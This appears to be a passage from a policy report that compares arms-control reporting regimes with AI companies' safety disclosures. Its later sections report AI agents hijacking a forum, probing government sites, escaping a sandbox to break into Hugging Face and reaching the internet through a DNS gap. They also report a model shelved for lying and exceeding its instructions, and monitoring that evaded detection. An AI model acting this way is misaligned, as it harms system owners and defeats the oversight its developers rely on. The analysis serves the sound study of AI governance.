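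The critics have a better case about the exercises of the preceding years. If the rules had counted all the troops in Zapad-2021, Russia would have had to admit observers or openly break its commitments in September 2021, five months before the invasion. That would not have stopped the war, but it would have given other governments an earlier and clearer signal.

### Russia stops sending data

In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it was withholding the yearly data on its forces. Gavrilov had explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's decision-making body for military matters. (Rosa Hernández dates the letter to January 2022, but it refers to the 2023 exchange, so it was probably written a year later.) He blamed the Czech Republic, which had suspended its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had refused to take part in the 2023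 exchange. He wrote that any Russian report would "for sure end up in the hands" of those two countries.

The letter also accused 29 states of sending notices late, the Netherlands of dropping Russia from its list of recipients, and Bulgaria, France and Poland of failing to invite Russians to military bases. The US State Department replied that the United States still sent its information to every OSCE state, including Russia. Its spokesman did not address Russia's compliance.

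Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, had given a more general reason in August 2022. He said that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence, which is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model. A country at war has an obvious reason to hide the strength of its units, and by March 2025 Ukraine had left the exchange too. But Russia had stopped inspections before the invasion, when Ukraine was the country at risk of attack.

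Russia continued some reporting. Davis notes, with some surprise, that in 2022 both Russia and Ukraine reported their arms imports and exports for 2021. This is roughly what the sceptics would predict, because a list of the previous year's exports reveals little about the army at the front.

Most other governments kept sending their data. By February 2023, 50 of the 57 states had done so, and Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine had sent theirs late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years.

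### What remains in force

The German Federal Foreign Office wrote in December 2025 that states still carried out many Vienna Document measures in the rest of the OSCE area, some of them under bilateral arrangements. These take place mainly between countries that do not expect to fight each other. EU and NATO members no longer send inspectors to Russia or Belarus, under a policy of "no business as usual". According to Graef, inspections had become a "fair-weather instrument" even before the war, with some states taking their partners' good faith for granted. He wrote in 2025 that no government had used the clause on unusual activities since March 2022.

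Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought a war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, apply the rules only in part, according to the German ministry. Azerbaijan was among the 50 states that had sent their figures by February 2023, while Armenia's were late. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force that September, so submitting its figures on time was not evidence of peaceful intentions.

Some openness survived. For the Zapad-2025 exercise that September, Belarus declared about 7,000 troops on its territory, too few to require observers, but invited foreign officers anyway. Representatives of 23 countries came, including the United States, Turkey and Hungary. They saw what Belarus chose to show them. Most of the exercise took place in Russia, and Putin put the total at 100,000 troops. The visit was of some use to neighbours such as Lithuania, but it did not replace an inspection at a site they chose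 themselves.

In December 2026, a return to the old arrangements looked unlikely. At the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Lugano, Russia and Belarus issued a joint statement of deep concern about the "militarization" of Europe (RIA Novosti, *Москва и Минск выразили озабоченность из-за милитаризации Европы*, 2026). Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, said that substantive talks on conventional arms control were impossible until the "root causes" of the crisis were gone (Popov, *В РФ заявили о невозможности диалога о контроле над вооружениями с Западом*, 2026).

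Zhdanova also questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), including verification, according to Vesti.ru's *В России усомнились в целесообразности участия ОБСЕ в контроле над вооружениями*. Russia has not renounced the Vienna Document, and said in 2023 that its actions would depend on how other countries fulfilled it. If Moscow now rejects the OSCE as a verifier, it will probably also resist Graef's proposal that the organization prepare to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine.

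## Whether legal duties, outside checks or agreed limits make reporting more effective

One possible explanation for the weak record of the three UN regimes is that no treaty required states to take part. Four other arrangements help to test this because each has a feature those regimes lack. One imposes a legal duty to report, another has agreed limits and inspections, a third sets a public spending target, and the fourth has experts question governments about their reports.

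### What a legal duty to report adds

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, comes closest to a test of legal duty alone, because it requires almost the same data as the Register. Its members must report the previous year's arms imports and exports, including small arms, by 31 May. By March 2019, according to Wezeman, 61 per cent of the members required to report on 2017 had done so, while only 25 per cent of UN members had reported to the Register.

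This comparison makes the treaty look better than it should, because the states that joined were already better at reporting. It is fairer to compare how the same states reported to each, as this table does using Wezeman's figures for 2017 and figures for 2024 from *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025).

| | Transfers in 2017 | Transfers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty members that reported to the treaty | 54 of 89 (61%) | 72 of 113 (64%) |
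| Treaty members that reported to the Register | 36 (about 40%) | 62 (55%) |
| Other UN members that reported to the Register | 12 of 94 (13%) | 6 of 78 (8%) |

For 2017, about 16 of the 36 points between the headline rates come from which states joined the treaty. The legal duty can explain at most the other 20. It may explain less, because the treaty has a secretariat that helps governments report, and some governments may have thought one report a year was enough. But the duty did have some effect. The Stimson Center's *ATT Annual Reports in Review* concluded that states that did not report to the Register did not report to the treaty either, but Wezeman later counted 18 that reported to the treaty and not to the Register.

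By 2024 the gap between the two rates had shrunk to nine points, mainly because many members now reuse their treaty report for the Register. More than half of the Register's 2024 returns were reused treaty reports, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025). The treaty's legal duty to report therefore now helps sustain the voluntary Register.

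A legal duty to report does not bind states outside the Arms Trade Treaty. By October 2025, 111 of the 193 UN members had not reported on 2024 to either system. Of these, 36 were treaty members that owed a report, including France. The rest included the United States and Russia, the two largest exporters of 2013–17, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Many of the largest importers do not belong either. Public treaty reports for 2024 listed about 500,000 exported major weapons but only 30,000 imported ones, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a transcript of a press briefing by researchers who review the reports each year.

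Compliance has fallen, though less than the headline rates suggest. Nijs gives a rate of 87 per cent for 2015 and 61 per cent for 2025, but governments have had ten years to send late reports for 2015. By the time members first met after each deadline, 72 per cent had reported for 2015 and between 54 and 64 per cent for later years. Early members have also reported more reliably than later ones. Of the 61 that owed a report for 2015, 83 per cent had reported on 2024 by March 2026, compared with 68 per cent of all members, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). This implies that only about half of the later joiners had reported. By October 2025, 23 members had never sent a report, and five of them owed ten each. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report.

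Treaty members may also restrict a report to other members. They withheld 8 per cent of reports from the public for 2015, 35 per cent for 2020 and 30 per cent for 2025. Returns to the Register are public. Of the 113 members that owed a treaty report on 2024, 50 published one, while 62 had a return in the Register, so the voluntary regime published figures from more of these states than the legal one did.

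Ten states, including China, Brazil and Slovakia, kept their treaty reports private but let the Register publish figures for the same year. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some states want to hide their small-arms exports. That may be true of China, whose submission to the Register covered only exports of major weapons, but Brazil, Lithuania and Slovakia published their small-arms exports in the Register.

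The treaty's clearest success is in small arms, which the Register only invites states to report. For the first year of treaty reporting, 58 members reported small-arms transfers under the treaty, while 23 states reported them to the Register (Costa and Holtom, 2026, *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*).

The quality of the reports has declined. The researchers at the UN briefing call a report "meaningfully transparent" if it is public, separates types of weapon, names the trading partners, gives numbers or values, and states whether the transfers were authorized or delivered. Almost half of the reports for 2015 met this definition. For 2024, only 26 members, or 23 per cent, sent a report that met it, the lowest share so far.

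Unlike the Register, the treaty also requires members to refuse an export if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use it for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. But Costa and Holtom note that members do not have to report the exports they refuse, so readers cannot use the reports to check whether governments follow this rule. Some members have recently restricted arms sales to countries at war. Spain imposed an embargo on Israel, and Switzerland, because of its neutrality, refused to authorize arms exports to the United States during the war with Iran. Andrea Varisco, who leads the review, said at the briefing that the treaty was not always the main or explicit reason for such decisions.

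### Limits that inspectors could check

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe combined a legal duty with limits and inspections. It allowed each bloc 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters (Kyiv Post). Members had 40 months to destroy or convert the surplus and could not refuse to let inspectors watch (NTI).

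By May 1996 the parties to the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty had cut more than 58,000 weapons, according to a history posted by the Federation of American Scientists. An early estimate was that the Warsaw Pact would have to destroy over 34,600 weapons, more than 30 per cent of its arsenal, and NATO about 3,700, or 6 per cent. The two totals may not be fully comparable, since the NATO estimate leaves out East German weapons. Inspectors made more than 4,000 visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

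Downs and colleagues doubted that treaties of this period contributed much, because the Soviet Union was collapsing. But Moscow's conduct suggests that it did not want to destroy all these weapons. It moved equipment east of the Urals, outside the area that the treaty covered, and reassigned some to the navy's ground troops and the strategic rocket forces. The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow gave way. It agreed to limit its naval infantry and coastal defence forces to 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 972 armoured vehicles, and to cut the same numbers on top of the cuts that the treaty already required (Federation of American Scientists). Moscow is unlikely to have promised these cuts without the treaty, so this is one of the best examples of constraint in the record.

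Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had not finished their cuts by the November 1995 deadline, and Russia promised to destroy its equipment beyond the Urals by 2000. Poland and Romania went on cutting because they had more weapons than they needed. The ceilings soon hardly mattered. By a later NATO count, the treaty's members had fewer than 25,000 tanks in total, although the limit was 40,000.

Russia also broke the treaty's separate limits for its flank regions, even after members raised them in 1996, though it stayed within its overall limit. It complained that the Baltic states had joined NATO without being covered by the treaty, and that the inspections were too intrusive. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022), Russia tried to foil Western inspections when it could. It suspended its participation in 2007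 and withdrew in 2023.

Yet Russia kept accepting inspections under the Vienna Document until January 2022. The treaty was legally stronger, but Russia abandoned it 14 years earlier, probably because it required more.

### A spending target without a treaty

NATO's non-binding spending guideline pushes governments to spend more on their armed forces. Members first agreed in 2006 to aim for 2 per cent of national output. By 2014 only the United States, Britain and Greece met the target, according to TRT Balkan's *NATO's 5% defence spending goal*, and Greece did so only because it could count civil and veterans' pensions.

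In September 2014, at a summit in Wales, NATO heads of government turned the guideline into a pledge to reach 2 per cent by 2024. They had never before made a spending pledge at that level, according to Doug Lute, then at the US mission to NATO, in FPRI's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024). NATO estimated in 2025 that every European member would meet the target by the end of that year (BISI's *NATO's 5% Target*). Members pledged to reach 5 per cent in The Hague in 2025.

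The pledge's effect is hard to isolate because Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, six months before the summit, and European Security & Defence's *Enhanced Resolve* (2024) says this prompted the pledge. The previous eight years are easier to interpret because NATO had the same target but Russia seemed less threatening. Spending made little progress towards 2 per cent in that period, so the public target did little by itself.

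Haesebrouck (2022) compared how allies that had made the same pledge acted in the first five years after the summit. Some were on track to meet it, others raised spending only modestly and a few cut it. The threat from Russia was governments' most important reason to spend more, while tight budgets held some back. This comparison can explain why allies differed, but it can't show whether the pledge led all of them to spend more than they otherwise would have. In War on the Rocks, supporters of the pledges argue that pledges raise spending and that harsh public criticism does not.

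Jens Krüger and Michael Neugart estimated what NATO members would have spent if Russia had not annexed Crimea (TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?*). Even a perfect estimate of this kind could not separate the effect of the pledge from the effect of fear of Russia, because without the annexation there might have been no pledge.

The timing also suggests that fear drove the increases in spending. According to BISI, European allies took an average of nine years to reach 2 per cent, so the average date was 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The pledge probably still helped defence ministries argue for money, because their heads of government had endorsed the target. It also gave governments a reason to count more spending as defence, as Greece did with its pensions.

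### Experts who question the report

The strongest statistical evidence on self-reporting comes from human rights. Members of the UN Convention Against Torture must report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. A committee of independent experts questions government representatives about the report in person and publishes its recommendations. Campaign groups can submit their own accounts, known as shadow reports.

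Beth Simmons, who had argued against von Stein that treaties can constrain states, studied the effects of this process with Cosette Creamer in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019). They used data on 154 member states from 1988 to 2014 and measured conduct by a score for protection from abuses such as torture, killings and disappearances. The score adjusts for monitors becoming stricter over time. One unit of the score is one standard deviation.

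To reduce the selection effect, they worked in two steps:

1. For each state and year, they estimated the probability of a review from the state's wealth, population, institutions, earlier protection score and past reviews, and from how many of its neighbours reported.
2. They gave more weight to states whose review history was unlikely given those traits, and then compared protection scores two years later. In simplified form, a reviewed state with a one in four chance of review counts four times.

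The weighting makes reviewed and unreviewed states alike only in the traits the researchers measured. They found that a single review had an effect of about 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero, but that each additional review in a state's history raised its score by about 0.235. By comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the army and police of officers from the authoritarian era.

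The result would hold up despite some hidden difference between the two groups, but it would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level if reviewed states were better by 0.1 for unobserved reasons. A difference of that size is less than half of the estimated effect, so the finding is encouraging but not secure. One reason to believe it is that states with good records were not more likely to report. States that had never reported by 2014 started with better protection on average, but reporting states overtook them.

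Some governments sent evasive reports, and autocracies often whitewashed their records. Creamer and Simmons argue that the process can still work because others correct the account. The committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each state's report, and Creamer and Simmons also looked for effects in the press and parliamentary debates in Latin America. The UN Register has no such step for correcting reports. When Ukraine and Kenya filed contradictory returns about 77 tanks, no committee asked either government to explain.

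Every report in the study was part of a process that included questioning, so the study cannot show what a report would achieve on its own. The researchers also expect the process to do little in stable autocracies, where people who protest risk repression. It may work less well for arms, because torture victims and their lawyers are usually in the reporting country, while the people most worried by its tanks live in neighbouring countries. The legal duty did not guarantee reports either. At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 members had not sent their first one.

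### The cases side by side

| Regime | Duty | Benchmark | Outside check | Consequence of falling short | Observed change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | None | None | The other party's return | Almost none | No known change in sales of major weapons |
| Vienna Document | Political | Size at which exercises need notice | Foreign inspectors | Public complaints | Some smaller exercises in 1987, but no restraint on Russia in 2021–22 |
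| Arms Trade Treaty | Legal | Ban on high-risk exports, which the reports do not cover | Researchers, for public reports only | Almost none | More reports, and some export bans with other motives |
| 1990 treaty on conventional forces | Legal | Ceilings on five types of weapon | Inspectors whom states could not refuse | Delayed ratification | More than 58,000 weapons cut, partly because the Cold War was ending |
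| NATO guideline | Political | 2% of national output | Other allies | Pressure from allies | Higher spending, mostly because of Russia |
| Convention Against Torture | Legal | Ban on torture | Expert committee and campaign groups | Published criticism | Modest improvement after repeated reviews |

Unlike the other regimes, the four with some effect had a standard that outsiders could compare with what governments did, and somebody with the access or motive to make the comparison. The Register has no standard, and the Arms Trade Treaty's reports leave out the refusals that would show whether members were keeping to the treaty's standard. Legal force does not explain which regimes changed conduct, since the treaty is law and has had little visible effect, while NATO's guideline and the Vienna Document were only promises and probably had some.

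This pattern comes from six cases, most of which differ in several features at once. Only the comparison between the Arms Trade Treaty and the Register comes close to isolating one feature, and it shows that a legal duty can bring in more reports without making them more open. In two of the four apparent successes, events outside the regime were pushing governments the same way. The case for expert review depends on a single study of torture, and nobody has tried such a review on arms returns.

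## What AI developers disclose, and whether disclosure has changed what they do

Developers of the most advanced AI models made their first joint safety promises in 2023, and lawmakers have since turned some of those promises into legal duties. Developers disclose mainly through safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, published with a model, reports the model's tests and known risks. As with the arms regimes, publishing these documents does not show that they are accurate, that developers changed their conduct, or that disclosure caused any change.

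### What companies promised and what is now law

| Arrangement | Force in December 2026 | What companies are asked to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Capabilities, limits and safety tests of new models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | A safety framework, with the level of risk the company would not accept |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Answers to an OECD questionnaire on managing risk |
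| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary way of meeting the EU AI Act | Model documentation and a safety framework, mostly for regulators |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Technical documentation and, for the riskiest models, serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious safety incidents |

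Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

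SB 53 comes closest to making the Seoul promise binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds, so a developer can comply while promising little. In Europe, more of the information goes to regulators than to the public. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

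These laws have already led OpenAI to publish a new document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI also kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, whose rules, according to the new document, sometimes go beyond the legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore put its legal obligations in one document and its more ambitious promises in another. If regulators hold OpenAI only to the first, it can still change the second whenever it likes.

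### How much companies publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the White House commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scores each of the 16 signatories against them. A company earns a point only if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what the indicator describes.

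The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 and Apple last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. This commitment had three indicators, so the other five companies together must have earned eight of a possible 15 points.

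A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories also do little model development, so the promise hardly suited them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor them.

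Two broader scorecards from December 2025 also gave low marks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on their disclosures about their models. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall comes from changes to the questions and the list of companies, so it is not a clean measure of growing secrecy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other five some form of D.

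None of these scores shows that the promises changed anything. In the White House study, the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and early signatories did better than late ones. A selection effect would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behavior.

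The Seoul deadline gives better evidence of cause. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI (2025) cited its December 2023 framework when it reported its progress before the Paris summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, within about a week of the deadline. They might have done so eventually anyway, but three large companies are unlikely to have picked the same week by chance, so the Seoul commitments probably did get more companies to publish.

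### Late reports and rewritten rules

Developers have been least reliable about publishing system cards when the product was ready before the card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Google's and OpenAI's excuses depended on a definition, as states' excuses often did when they left a weapon or an exercise out of their reports.

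Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI took weeks to reveal that its agents had taken over the forum, an episode it described as similar to a better-known break-in at another company. OpenAI's defence was that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. There was little agreement on what counts as a reportable event, but a company that knows its agents have done this does not need an industry standard to tell the forum's owner or the public.

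In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that, according to the evaluation group Transluce, agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the article appeared.

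Companies can also change their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the industry norm. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to hold back training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework that August, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) presents as an admission that the framework was out of date.

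Revision can be reasonable. Much of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. But each of these companies wrote its own promises, judged whether it had kept them, and decided when to replace them. To judge whether a rule constrained a company, we have to look at what happened when following it put the company at a disadvantage.

### What the public version of Anthropic's risk report left out

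Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks its models pose, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of them. For its review of a report on sabotage, METR received non-public evidence and a fuller text than the published one (METR, 2026). In May 2026 METR issued a review of a section on the risks of automated research, along with an updated version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026). Outside review may therefore affect what a company publishes as well as how readers judge it.

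Material that companies withhold from a report may not be important to its conclusions. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to the report's conclusions.

In its next review, the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the 186-page report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that made it look bad. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the critic thezvi, lists several, including training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and a case in which unrestricted agents had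 access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them.

In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

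METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Even so, this was selective disclosure on a point that mattered to the conclusion.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed about why. If METR is right, the low rating will last only as long as the models' abilities stay limited, and Anthropic is working to extend them.

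### The threshold that OpenAI reached in August 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best test of whether a published framework constrains a company. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model it was assessing, had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

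"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches it, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as a commitment to pause. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

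On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run. It gave the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding as reasons.

The effects of the break-in and of the published threshold can be partly separated, because some of the new rules applied to many models and others only to Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted certain uses of its models in research right after the break-in. The tighter monitoring of training also covered every model at or above a certain level of ability. These steps look like a reaction to the incident. But after the finding of 7 August, OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it said it applied its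 strictest security rules to Astra because the model might have critical capability. The published threshold therefore seems to have changed what OpenAI did.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it monitored, and said that the stricter security had delayed its research. These burdens gave the commitment some depth by the measure that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties.

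There are three reasons to be cautious about calling it a constraint. OpenAI might have treated a model this dangerous the same way under an unpublished internal rule. It announced its finding on Astra before it announced the pause, but outsiders learned of the pause only afterwards, so they could not check its dates or extent. The delay was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed by 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

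Staff may have had more influence than the public. Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Researchers who see the models every day can tell that something is wrong without a published report, and they are hard to replace. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Forlini points out that OpenAI had still not released a full account of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could not judge whether the new rules were adequate.

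### The second pause and the rule that failed

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

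A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. If this alert counted as serious, as an unauthorised route to the internet surely should, the run went on for about five times as long as the rule allowed. Because OpenAI had published both the rule and the incident, outsiders could compare the two, which is rarely possible with these frameworks.

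OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved false, the argument for continuing no longer held.

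This was an internal standard, not a published commitment. Eight days after the breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and described full safety cases as "aspirational". The company had told the public that it was strengthening its safeguards, but not that it would stop training if this assumption failed.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a reason for the wider pause. OpenAI announced that pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and in August members of Congress had stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September Sam Altman,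 OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies after public warnings from former researchers. But OpenAI had stopped the affected run before the story broke, and it gave a good technical reason for the wider pause. Knowing when it decided on the wider pause would help to settle the matter. The safety case was probably the main reason if OpenAI decided on 21 September, but the headlines probably mattered too if it decided on the afternoon of 25 September.

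Law played no visible part. OpenAI's August account of its new safeguards cites the company's own framework and no statute. In the week of the second pause, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". California's incident reporting rules may have affected what OpenAI told officials in private, but they do not require a company to stop training.

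OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The changes that followed lasted longer. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company moved its frontier training to environments with no live internet access and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. These are changes in conduct, if they work as described. But they fix a failure that OpenAI found in its own system, and the company would have had reason to fix it even if nobody outside had heard of it.

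### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement at working without human help.

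OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive for the company of those described here, and the easiest for outsiders to confirm, because the product did not appear. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* attributes the decision to the company's own safety and alignment standards. These are separate from the capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold and OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. The company had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it had not published a pass mark. Outsiders therefore know that the model failed a test, but not how badly it failed or whether the same test would have stopped an earlier model.

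The news reports do not suggest that publicity caused the decision, because the newspaper reported the cancellation after it had happened. Fear of future publicity may have contributed. OpenAI was preparing for an expected stock market listing, and after the summer's incidents another model that exceeded its instructions could have been very damaging. Commercial reasons may also have made the choice easier. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, and demand for it was so heavy that OpenAI had temporarily paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan, so the company had less need of another model that October than usual. There is no evidence that either consideration was decisive, and Jain's explanation is specific enough to take seriously.

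Disclosure rules did little to reveal the case, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper found out. Companies publish system cards with the models they release, so they publish none for a model they hold back, much as arms exporters' reports omit the sales they refuse. If OpenAI or its rivals shelved other models for similar reasons and nothing leaked, the public record would make them look less cautious than they were.

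## Which findings about arms reporting apply to AI companies

Shelved models leave a gap in the public record, one of several that AI disclosure shares with arms reporting. A company reporting on its own models is in much the same position as a government reporting on its own weapons. It knows more than its readers, some of whom are rivals, and it benefits if they are reassured. But companies keep secrets mostly to stay ahead of competitors, not to survive a war as armies do, so findings about arms reporting may not hold for them.

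### Who is missing

Many of the largest arms importers do not report to the Register, and participation in AI assessments is similarly incomplete. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026. No Chinese developer did, and neither did xAI, one of the lowest scorers on Stanford's transparency index. METR's findings therefore cover only companies that were willing to let outsiders examine them, another example of the selection effect.

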